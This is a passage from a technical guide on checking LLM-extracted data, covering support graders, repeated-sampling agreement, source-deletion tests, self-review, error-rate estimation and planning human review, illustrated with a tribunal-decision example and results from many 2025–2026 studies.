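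The obvious remedy is to give the checker more of the document. Kumar and colleagues tested how much it needs, using 166 AI-written answers in which people had marked the errors. The checker found 90.8% of the errors when it saw the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, and 92.7% when it saw the whole source. But with the whole source, false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and both rates are high.

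The nearest sentences would often be enough to find the corrected date, since the correction also mentions the decision date. But they could miss a general statement such as "all dates in this decision are those of the French original". With a document as short as the tribunal decision, there is no reason to leave anything out.

bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, did this with whole research papers. GPT-5.6 Luna extracted records of experiments on recycling PET plastic, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each record with the full paper. Many papers describe a series of experiments with the same catalyst but different amounts, temperatures or times. A record can therefore combine real numbers from two experiments, and a checker that sees one number with one short quotation has no way to notice.

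People reviewed 112 of the records and agreed with the grader's verdict on 96, or 85.7%. The sample was deliberately difficult because it included all 51 records on which the grader disagreed with a simpler check against reference data. The reviewers agreed with the grader on 43 of those 51. They also confirmed all 49 sampled records that both methods had accepted.

Most of the grader's mistakes were probably false alarms. Both methods rejected 12 records, and the published totals imply that the reviewers accepted eight of them. The reviewers also checked 120 corrections proposed by the grader. About half fixed a real error, nearly all the others replaced one acceptable form with another, and four were wrong. Applying all these corrections automatically would do little harm, but discarding every record the grader questioned would lose a lot of good data.

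The grader accepted 67.5% of the 3,942 records as written, proposed changes to 30.5%, mostly to the amounts of catalyst and solvent, and rejected the other 2%. Even with the full paper, it checked only the records it received, so it could not report experiments that the extractor had missed.

A grader given evidence on both sides of a claim may still fail to report the conflict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested four models on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The prompt offered "conflicting" as a verdict, explained when to use it and gave three examples. The models still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of the claims.

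In a separate request, Xu asked the models only whether the evidence was two-sided. Two models gave usable results, and each recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases it had previously got wrong. The cases were real-world claims, such as whether face masks cause hypoxia, and Xu did not independently check the dataset's labels. Two decision dates in one document should be easier to spot, but it still makes sense to ask separately whether the document gives any other value for the field, or to have ordinary code list every date for a reviewer to compare.

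### How model graders go wrong

Peisakhovsky and colleagues analysed 150 missed errors and 100 false alarms from each of four models to learn why models make mistakes when detecting unsupported statements in summaries.

Many false alarms came from models treating details missing from the summary as inconsistencies, even though they were instructed to check only what was in it. In extraction, a grader that does this might reject the correct hearing date because the value doesn't include Toronto. Another common cause of false alarms was failing to make a simple deduction from the text. This would affect values such as the 17 days between hearing and decision, which the grader has to work out from two dates.

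The models missed errors most often because they accepted true statements that were absent from the source. To test whether the truth of these statements was the reason, annotators replaced each added fact with a similar but false one, such as a different British city for London. The checker caught 88.1% of these false versions, although it had missed all the originals. So if the source says only "A. Moreau", the checker would be more likely to flag "Fiona Moreau" than "Anne Moreau", even though the source supports neither first name.

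A grader may use a different test for hallucination from the one the user has in mind. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two tests. The first counts an answer as hallucinated if the reference text fails to support any part of it. The second counts it as hallucinated only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false factual claim. "Anne Moreau" is a hallucination under the first test but not under the second.

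Researchers tested two grading criteria, support and truth, with seven graders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. People had labelled the answers for truth. For most combinations of grader and answering model, switching the prompt from support to truth improved agreement with the human labels and reduced the bias towards false alarms. Extraction graders need to check for support instead, and a prompt that asks whether a value is "accurate" or "correct" may lead them to check for truth.

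A grading prompt for the panel member could look like this:

```
Field: panel member (the person who decided the case)
Value: Anne Moreau
Passage: Panel member A. Moreau.

Does the passage support every part of the value?
Do not consider whether the value is true in the world.
Do not object to details that the value leaves out.
```

None of these studies tested this wording. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told their models to ignore omissions, with limited success, so the user should try the prompt on known cases such as "Anne Moreau" before relying on it.

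Models missed more inconsistent summaries when Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked them for a yes or no on the whole summary than when they asked them to list every error. For a record with several fields, asking for a verdict on each field is therefore better than asking for one verdict on the whole record.

### Results with newer graders

The models in that study were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, which are now old. More recent tests show better results in some respects, though none repeats the SafePassage experiment.

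*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three graders with two human annotators on claims from AI search answers. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the first annotator on 90% of claims and with the second on 95%. The figures were 82% and 94% for GPT-5.2, and 80% and 90% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The annotators agreed with each other on 88% of a small shared set, so some of the disagreement reflects borderline cases. For example, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

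In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They took a long report on 25 topics and changed about 60% of its claims, for example by altering a date or reversing cause and effect. Eight graders then judged 624 pairs, each consisting of a claim and a cited web page.

The graders rejected about 86% of the subtlest false edits and nearly all plain negations. Their main error was rejecting claims that the source supported. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of these claims and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The graders' F1 scores for identifying supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. These differences were within the margin of error, although the most expensive grader cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. These scores are not comparable with SafePassage's, which measure how well a scorer identifies hallucinated values.

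Leung and colleagues designed the test to be difficult, and only 18% of the claims were supported. In a typical extraction job, most values are correct, so a grader that wrongly rejects even a modest share of them can produce more false alarms than real errors. This is tolerable if a person reads the flagged cases. Since price did not predict quality well, a cheap grader is worth trying first on a sample of the user's own documents.

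### Whether a checker points to the right place

A warning saves a reviewer more time if it also shows which part is wrong. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could locate errors in medical statements. They had a language model insert one error into each of 300 correct statements and record its exact position, then ran several detectors on the 295 usable statements.

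The detectors divide a text into units of different sizes and rank them by how suspicious they look. A whole sentence is more likely than a single phrase to contain the error by chance, so Chen and colleagues subtract the success rate of a randomly chosen unit:

$$\text{lift} = \text{hit rate of the top-ranked unit} - \text{hit rate of a random unit}$$

| Method | Unit | Hit rate (%) | Random unit (%) | Lift (points) |
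|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, a model trained to mark errors | Marked words | 55.3 | 18.8 | 36.5 |
| Entailment model | Clause | 62.0 | 41.7 | 20.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | Sentence | 81.4 | 68.7 | 12.6 |
| AdaTriple, which uses a knowledge graph | Pair of terms and their relation | 39.3 | 36.0 | 3.3 |

FAVA's figure counts a hit if any of its marked passages overlaps the error, so it isn't quite comparable with the others.

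AdaTriple was the most elaborate of these systems. It breaks a statement into triples, such as "bipolar – causes – diagnostic instability", and checks each one against medical knowledge. For 41% of the statements, none of the triples overlapped the error, so AdaTriple could not show where the error was, although developers often promote such systems as explainable because every warning comes with a specific triple. AdaTriple's lift was not statistically different from zero, even though its F1 for detecting hallucinated answers was the second best of five methods. The researchers had developed AdaTriple themselves in earlier work, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

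Detectors that return one verdict for the whole answer, including one that used a language model as a grader, scored zero because the test required a position and they had no way to indicate one. The score doesn't show that a language model can't find an error when asked to.

Real errors may also be harder to locate than inserted ones. Chen and colleagues had three language models mark the wrong words in 40 hallucinated medical answers, and a human expert reviewed 18 of these markings. The expert fully accepted only one, mainly because the answers tended to reverse a study's whole conclusion.

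Extraction avoids much of this difficulty because a record already consists of small units. If the scorer checks each field separately and rejects "Panel member: J. Burrow", the reviewer knows where to look. For a compound value such as "Anne Moreau", where only "Anne" lacks support, it helps to check the first name and surname separately.

The reviewer also needs to know where to look in the source. Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the grader to cite one for every objection. This reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered recall by only half a percentage point. For "Anne Moreau", the grader would cite sentence 3, and the reviewer could see that the sentence gives only an initial.

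## Repeating or altering the request

A support scorer compares one finished record with the document. A user can also repeat the request to see whether a value stays the same, or alter the document to see whether the value changes with it. Both tests need only the model's outputs.

### Counting agreement

The simplest test runs the same request K times and counts how often each value comes back. If $v_k$ is the value from run k, the agreement for a value v is

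$$a(v) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{v_k = v\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if run k returned v and 0 otherwise. The runs must be free to differ. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero and got nearly identical results from repeated requests. Agreement at that setting says little about accuracy.

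Suppose the hearing-type field accepts free text or null, and ten runs on the tribunal decision return "in person" four times, "in-person hearing" twice, null three times and "virtual" once. The agreement for "in person" is 0.4 if the code compares exact strings, but 0.6 if it counts "in-person hearing" as the same answer.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups answers by meaning and also measures how widely they spread. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, describes these steps:

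1. Sample K answers to the same request.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, according to a natural language inference model.
3. Estimate the probability of each group as its share of the answers, $p_m = |C_m| / K$.
4. Compute the entropy over the M groups:

$$H = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m \log p_m$$

The ten runs form groups of six, three and one, so H is 0.90 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all the runs agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the four runs outside the largest group had each given a different answer, agreement would still be 0.6, but H would rise to 1.23. One version of semantic entropy weights the groups by token probabilities. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the counting version above as compatible with black-box models.

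Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, argues that semantic entropy can't be applied directly to extraction, where a value has to match the reference almost exactly. For dates and codes, normalising the values and counting them is usually enough. Names need more care because "Anne Moreau" implies "A. Moreau" but not the reverse, so merging the two would hide the unsupported first name.

### How a form can produce agreement

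In the earlier constrained-decoding example, a schema without null raised the probability of "in person" to 87.5%. Ten runs with that schema would return "in person" about nine times on average, and all ten would return it about one time in four (0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). If the schema permitted null, about nine of the ten runs would return null. The user should therefore add null to the schema before measuring agreement, and count null as an answer.

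Kumar, who works at the software company Perfios, checks extracted values by prompting the model in two ways. The first is to request a specific field, which tends to produce a value even when the document has none. The second is to have the model scan the document and list the values it finds. A value that appears only in response to the first prompt is suspect. On 267 invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, agreement across five repeats had an AUROC of 0.744. A small classifier that used only the agreement between the answers to the two prompts reached 0.828. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it was trained on labelled examples.

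### Tests on extracted values

Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, ran seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on 18 papers about a heart protein. The models got 76.4% of the values right in every run and 4.4% wrong in every run. The other 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others, and the errors that repetition can expose are in this group.

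Taking the majority answer from five runs helped unstable models most. Kimi K2.6's accuracy rose from an average of 82.5% per run to 89.0%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 95.7% to 96.7%.

In a separate task, the models judged whether ten papers met each of 23 reporting criteria. The table covers the judgements on which two human reviewers agreed with each other:

| Split among five runs of one model | Majority matched the reviewers (%) |
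|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2 |
| 4–1 | 65.0 |
| 3–2 | 55.2 |

Even one dissenting run was a strong warning, at least for yes-or-no questions.

Agreement worked much less well on financial documents. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the bank OCBC had two smaller models read images of invoices and advertising orders. The AUROC of five-run agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.73, about the same as for the confidence scores the models wrote beside their values. With a limit of 10% errors among automatically accepted fields, the bank could have used agreement to accept fewer than one field in 200. Jin and colleagues explain that many of the errors were systematic, meaning the model returned the same wrong value each time. A bad scan of the tribunal decision could likewise produce 13 February in all ten runs.

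Changing the prompt or the model makes such repetition less likely. In *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated*, GPT-5.2 labelled files in biomedical repositories. Repeated runs disagreed on about 4.6% of the files, runs with different prompts on 8–9%, and runs with different model variants on 11–14%. Not all of the extra disagreement is useful, because some of it comes from the weaker variant's mistakes. But in the reporting task by Romanov and colleagues, a vote among five different models matched the reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for a vote among five runs of one model.

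### When different models share an error

Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, had four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extract 22 fields from 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items. Of these answers, 129 (14.2%) didn't match the experts' reference. Most of the mismatches were differences in wording, and only 43 (4.7%) remained once reviewers allowed for that. Unanimous answers were far more reliable for simple fields, matching the reference exactly in 96.6% of cases for the simplest fields but in only 8 of 21 for the hardest.

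Sanlier and colleagues also found that the models agreed more with each other than with the experts, and they interpret this as a sign of shared errors. The reference used different labels for some fields, which weakens this evidence.

Comparing the answers of only two models can miss most of the problems. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* by Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both fully right on 315 of 384 fields from surgical papers. Only one was fully right on 24 fields, so comparing their answers would reveal a problem there. Neither was fully right on the other 45, where a comparison would reveal a problem only if their answers differed.

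Exam questions give clearer evidence of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, so replacing weak models with strong ones may not make errors more independent.

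One model can also be consistently wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from the older GPT-4.1 to difficult science questions. In sets where at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

These questions are much harder than finding a decision date, but a multiple-choice question resembles a field with a short list of permitted values. Several models may well all assume that hearings in 2012 took place in person. Disagreement between models is a good reason to check a value, but they can also agree on one that the document doesn't support.

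### Removing or changing the source

Deleting the cited passage tests whether the model's answer depended on it. For the decision date, code removes "Decision 3 February 2012." and sends the rest of the tribunal decision with the same prompt and schema. The date field must accept null.

| Decision date after the deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| null | The original value depended on the deleted sentence |
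| 2012-01-17 | The model filled the gap with the hearing date |
| 2012-02-03 | The value came from elsewhere in the text or from outside it |

In the last case, the user should search the remaining text for the date in other formats. A longer decision might repeat the date in a header, which would be a legitimate second source. The short decision gives the date only once, so the model must have got it from outside the text. It might have come from a file name, an example in the prompt or a copy of the decision in the training data. The model could also have guessed it, but that is unlikely for a full date.

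The user can change the date instead of deleting it. If the sentence now reads "9 February 2012", a model that relies on it should return 2012-02-09. The code has to change every mention of the date, and the new date should be plausible, because the model might correct a decision date that falls before the hearing.

Suppose the model returns "in person" and cites "Heard at Toronto". If it still returns "in person" after those words are removed from the document, it probably chose the answer first and then found the citation to justify it. If it returns null, it relied on those words, but they may still not be enough evidence for the answer.

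Deleting a passage therefore tests whether the model's answer depends on it, not whether the passage supports the answer. A model that wrongly named J. Burrow as the panel member would probably stop doing so once the sentence about counsel was deleted, so the wrong value would pass the test. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call dependence contributive attribution and support corroborative attribution, much the same as the earlier distinction between faithful and correct citations. Dependence matters when the user tests a model on public documents and then uses it on confidential ones, because answers remembered from training would make the test results look too good.

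Outputs vary between runs, so comparing both versions of the request requires several runs of each. A drop from ten out of ten to zero is clear, but a drop from seven to four could easily be chance.

The user can also leave out the whole document. *CAR* (2026), a method for ranking search results, compares how consistent a model's answers are with and without a document. If the model answers "in person" nine times out of ten without the tribunal decision and eight times with it, the decision has contributed nothing to that value. This version of the earlier with-and-without comparison doesn't require token probabilities.

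### ContextCite and the number of requests

Deleting only the cited passage can't show which other passage the model used. ContextCite looks for it across the whole document:

1. Split the document into d sentences.
2. Make a few dozen versions of the document, each with a random selection of sentences removed.
3. For each version, compute the probability p that the model would give its original answer.
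4. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from the sentences present:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the version contains sentence i and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits this task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 versions of a text with 98 sentences.

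Random removal also helps when the document repeats a fact. If two sentences give the decision date, deleting either one alone changes nothing, but about a quarter of the random versions will lack both.

Step 3 requires the probability of a fixed answer under many different documents, which hosted models don't provide. A user could estimate it by sampling each version several times, but this takes many more requests. For a document with 98 sentences and three cited values, the extra requests would be:

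| Test | Extra requests | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs instead of one | 9 | No |
| Delete the passage cited for each value | 3 | No |
| Delete every sentence in turn | 98 | No, if the test is whether the value changes |
| ContextCite with 32 versions | 32 | Yes |
| 32 versions, sampled ten times each | 320 | No |

One GPT-5.2 run cost about 25 cents per paper in the study by Vivekanantha and colleagues. At that price, the three deletions would cost about 75 cents and the 320 requests about $80. For most users, it makes sense to delete only the cited passages, and only for a sample of documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their method on question answering and summaries, so its accuracy on extracted fields is still unclear.

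### Asking the model to review its own record

A second request can instead show the model the record it produced and ask it to correct any mistakes. *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction* (2023) reported that this helped but was expensive and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

Later tests found smaller benefits. When Li and colleagues had three models extract data from 58 medical trials, self-review raised recall by 1.8 percentage points and precision by 0.1. Merging the three models' outputs raised recall by 5.9 points and precision by 2.0. Prompts that named the relevant outcomes for each medical topic raised recall by 14.8 points but lowered precision by 0.8, so describing the fields better improved recall much more than self-review did.

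Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, got mixed results when they had three models from 2024 review their own answers. On trial outcomes, self-review raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's share of error-free values from 28% to 63%, mainly because the model filled in values it had previously left out. But in the first of three sessions, errors rose from 77 to 91 for ChatGPT-4o and from 31 to 47 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Processing took up to about three times as long. The prompt told the models to "find problems with your answer", which may have encouraged them to change correct values.

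Telling a model about its past mistakes may not help either. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, tried this while developing a system to extract data from farming studies. They report that the model didn't reliably avoid repeating the errors, but give no figures. In their main experiment, a single direct prompt did better overall than two more elaborate systems.

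Self-review seems most useful for finding omissions, but asking a model to look again at an empty field also gives it another chance to invent a value. If a review of the tribunal record changes the hearing type from null to "in person", the new value needs its own quotation and a check that the quotation supports it. Code should keep both versions of the record and list every change.

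## Measuring error rates and planning human review

Quotation checks, support scorers and repeated requests can flag doubtful values, but they don't show how many wrong values remain in the finished records. To estimate that, someone has to fill in some of the records by hand and compare them with the model's.

### Building a labelled sample

The sample should be a random selection from the documents the user wants to process, including any bad scans. A person reads each document and fills in the schema without seeing the model's answers, noting the supporting passage for every value. If a value isn't in the document, the person writes "not stated", so that blank fields also have a correct answer.

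The user can count errors by type for each field: inventions (values for fields that the document leaves blank), misreadings, real values under the wrong field, added details and omissions. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test of AI-assisted extraction from health economics studies, reports an average accuracy of 73%. Wrong values were most common for costs (25%), and missing values for patient characteristics (18%). A reviewer would therefore need to check the costs the tool returned and search the papers for patient details it missed.

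A random sample may contain few decisions that omit the hearing type, so the test on decisions known to omit it is useful here too. The user can enlarge that test set by deleting the relevant sentence from other decisions. The set needs its own error rate, separate from the random sample's. If the model fills in a hearing type for 8% of the decisions that omit it, and 40% of all decisions omit it, about 3.2% of all records will contain an invented hearing type.

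If the schema has a status field, that field also needs its own score. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions about products in shopping livestreams, with some of the evidence removed or altered. The model with the highest answer accuracy answered 86.83% of the questions correctly, but it correctly identified the state of the evidence, such as missing or conflicting, in only 38.50% of cases.

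### How the denominator changes the rate

Suppose a sample of 200 decisions, with five fields each, produces 700 filled values, of which 35 are unsupported. Twenty of the 35 are inventions, in a total of 290 fields that the decisions leave blank. The errors fall in 28 different decisions. Five of them are misspelled names of panel members, each spelled differently. These invented numbers give the following rates:

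| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported values among all fields | 35/1,000 | 3.5% |
| Unsupported values among filled values | 35/700 | 5.0% |
| Inventions among blank fields | 20/290 | 6.9% |
| Decisions with at least one unsupported value | 28/200 | 14% |
| Wrong names among distinct panel members | 5/25 | 20% |

The last rate is so high because correct names repeat and misspellings usually don't. The 195 correct records name only 20 people, while each misspelling adds another name to the list. So although only 2.5% of the panel-member values are wrong, a fifth of the names on a list of panel members compiled from the records would be wrong.

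Empty fields can also make a system look more accurate than it is. *HUGO-CS* (Price, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to collect data on experiments in cold spraying, a way of building up metal by firing powder at a surface at supersonic speed. The schema has 144 fields, and many of them are blank for a typical paper. On a test sample, average accuracy was 94.55% over all fields, but precision on the filled fields was only 84.95%.

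Invalid outputs cause a similar problem. Shan and colleagues count hallucinations only among outputs that fit the schema. Judged from that rate alone, a model that broke the format on the hardest questions would seem more reliable than it was, so they also report the share of outputs that fit the schema.

### The 172-billion-token study

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured invention on a much larger scale, processing 172 billion tokens with 35 open-weight models. Roig works at the AI company Kamiwaza, which developed the method:

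1. A program fills a database with invented people, organisations and facts.
2. Templates turn the database into readable documents.
3. The program writes questions from the same database, including some that the documents can't answer.
4. Code compares the model's answers with the database.

The correct answer to every question is known from the start, and no language model writes the documents or grades the answers. Some of the unanswerable questions are about people or organisations that don't exist. Others are about an optional detail that a particular document leaves out, as the tribunal decision leaves out the hearing type. The fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions that the model answers anyway. Roig separately measures how often models find facts that are in a single document.

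Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. The documents totaled 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, although many models couldn't handle the longer sets. The table gives each model's best result across the four temperatures, so rates at ordinary settings would be somewhat worse.

| Model | Facts found, 32K (%) | Fabrication, 32K (%) | Fabrication, 128K (%) | Fabrication, 200K (%) |
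|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.72 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47 | 3.37 | 12.43 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 97.32 | 6.55 | 7.22 | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.84 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 94.64 | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.08 | 26.51 | 30.62 | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.73 | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18 | 49.50 | 56.67 | not tested |

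GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, but Llama invented answers to about half of the unanswerable questions and GLM to about one in 30. The median model invented answers to about a quarter. A test limited to values the documents contain would not reveal the difference between Llama and GLM.

Fabrication usually rose with input length. Of the 26 models Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more at the longer length. Roig also reports that the lowest rate rose from 1.19% at 32,000 tokens to 3.19% at 128,000 and more than 10% at 200,000. The last increase partly reflects which models could be tested at 200,000 tokens, since GLM 4.5 wasn't among the 11 that were. Qwen3 Next was among them, and its rate rose only from 7.04% to 10.25%.

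These lengths apply to requests that contain many documents. A single tribunal decision is far shorter than 32,000 tokens, so sending each decision separately avoids most of the problem.

Setting the temperature to zero, a common precaution, gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, but a higher temperature gave less fabrication in 53% of them. Zero temperature also made some models more likely to repeat themselves endlessly. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did so in 2.59% of its answers at zero temperature and in 0.05% at the highest setting.

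### Results for newer models

The best models have since improved a great deal. Working with Kamiwaza and using the same method, Lewis (2026) published results for 91 models in June in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-397B correctly declined to answer 99.7% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT-5.4 declined 99.3%. Longer contexts now harm these models' ability to find facts more than their ability to decline. On questions about a single document, Qwen's accuracy fell from 99.1% at 32,000 tokens to 95.4% at 200,000.

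Other recent models do less well when the question suggests an answer. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) tests models on 204 claims about figures that a company's transcript never mentions, such as a specific amount of carbon emissions. The transcript was surrounded by documents about other companies, up to a million tokens in total for some models. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "not mentioned" 98.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 67.2% and GPT-5.4-mini 33.3%. The strict scoring also counts a plain "no" as a hallucination, although a model could mean only that the company reported no such figure. Claude Fable 5 made no errors, but it searched the text with tools instead of reading it all at once.

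Both tests ask questions one at a time and allow the model to decline. A schema with required fields may produce many more invented values, as it did for GPT-5.5 in Usman's experiments. Published rates can therefore help users choose a model, but they can't replace a test with the user's own schema.

### Tasks where invention is rare

In some extraction tasks, most errors involve real values. Price and colleagues sent the riskiest articles to human annotators, then labelled a random 20 of the rest by hand. Those 20 articles contained 80 experiments that met the dataset's rules. The model returned 77 records, of which 69 matched a real experiment.

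Many of the unmatched records contained real values that the model had grouped wrongly or should have left out. One paper measured both strength and hardness in six experiments, but the model reported twelve because it put the strength and hardness values in separate records. From another paper, the model extracted two strength values from a summary of earlier work, which the rules excluded. These two papers alone could account for all eight unmatched records.

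This sample leaves out the riskiest articles, so it doesn't show the error rate for the whole collection. As with J. Burrow, a search of the source would find all of these numbers, so a reviewer also has to check whether each one belongs in the record.

Vivekanantha and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical papers. Most faulty outputs were partly correct, often missing a small detail such as a range. Other errors attached a surgical technique to the wrong operation. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers about a collection of news and legal documents. Most were errors such as describing a document's audience without evidence or presenting a senator's opinion as fact, rather than invented names or numbers. Those answers were prose, but a free-text field such as "reasons for decision" could fail in the same way.

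### How many errors to expect

A low error rate per value can still affect many documents. If a share p of the values is unsupported and each document has n values, the chance that a document contains at least one unsupported value is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With p = 0.05 and n = 9, this gives 1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37, or 37% of documents.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a bad scan can cause errors in several fields at once. Hagar and colleagues also found that wrong answers usually contained several hallucinations. If the same number of errors were grouped three to a document, only 15% of documents would be affected. Counting the affected documents in the sample directly avoids the independence assumption.

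A checker reduces the number of unsupported values but rarely removes them all. If 500 of 10,000 extracted values are unsupported and the checker catches 85.7% of them (the recall reported for SafePassage), about 71 will remain.

The number of false alarms depends on the mix of good and bad values. If a scorer has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of the good values, its precision is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

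With r = 0.857 and an illustrative f = 0.01, 96% of the warnings are right if 20% of the values are bad. That share falls to 82% if 5% of the values are bad, and to 30% if 0.5% are. So after a team switches to a better extraction model, most of its scorer's warnings may be false, even though the scorer hasn't changed. Recall doesn't depend directly on the proportion of bad values, but it can fall if the new model makes subtler errors.

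A small sample can't establish that errors are very rare. If 300 randomly chosen values contain no errors, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which is about 1%. Among 10,000 values, that allows for 100 unsupported ones. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of values checked, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 values. If the 300 values are spread evenly over five fields, the limit for each field is about 5%. Clustered errors make the true limits higher, because ten values from one document tell the user less than ten values from ten documents.

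### Choosing what people check

Checking everything by hand is usually too slow. Price and colleagues took an average of 91 minutes to label an article, while the model took 2.4. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* recommends concentrating human checks on known weak points and high-impact results, because a full second review would cancel the time saved. Li and colleagues propose three levels of automation, depending on how complex and risky each type of data is.

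For the tribunal records, a person should always check:

- any field where one error could do serious harm, such as a decision date that sets a deadline for appeal, however low its measured error rate
- any field with a high error rate in the labelled sample
- any value that failed a quotation check, a support check or a comparison between runs
- any empty field that documents of this type nearly always fill, such as the panel member

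Errors often concentrate in a few fields. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude got 98 of 1,873 items from medical trials wrong, and 79 of those errors were in numbers of participants. Checking only the participant numbers would have exposed about 80% of the errors.

Unusual values are also worth checking, although they may be correct. In the cold-spray data, an elongation of 60.3% stood out because similar materials averaged 4.7%. The paper did report this value, and an extra processing step explained it.

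The user should also draw a random sample from the values that passed every check, because any errors left there will otherwise go straight into use. In the earlier example with 71 remaining errors, about 0.75% of the values that passed are unsupported, so a random sample of 300 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one unsupported value. If the sample contains an error, the user should check the same field in more records, since the cause may have affected them too.

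Checking a sample of extracted values can't find omissions, so some checks should cover whole documents. Price and colleagues also used a second prompt to ask only how many experiments a paper described and what they measured. They compared the answer with the number of extracted records and sent the 69 articles with the largest estimated gaps to annotators. This recovered 554 missing experiments, many of them reported only in figures. For a decision with several hearings, the user could likewise compare the number of hearings with the number of extracted hearing dates.

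### What reviewers miss

People often accept a computer's answer too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its strength depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task very close to checking extracted values. Their 2,784 participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI", and judged whether that value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves and based the errors on real mistakes by language models.

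Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as confused digits, and 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the values that broke a written rule about what counted. In the tribunal decision, a reviewer would probably notice the incorrect date, 13 February, more often than an "in person" that doesn't fit the field's definition.

A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. People with more favourable views of AI accepted more wrong values. Participants who had to type in a correction rejected fewer values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Every participant saw a suggested value, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have missed without one. The participants were online workers, not specialists.

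Reviewers may still miss some unsupported values. In the example with 500 such values, the scorer flags about 429 and misses the other 71. If reviewers reject only 77% of the flagged values, another 99 stay in the records, which raises the total left there from 71 to 170.

Showing reviewers the model's answer can still be better than having them work alone, because people also miss things when they read long records. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found that model extraction with human verification was more accurate than fully manual review.

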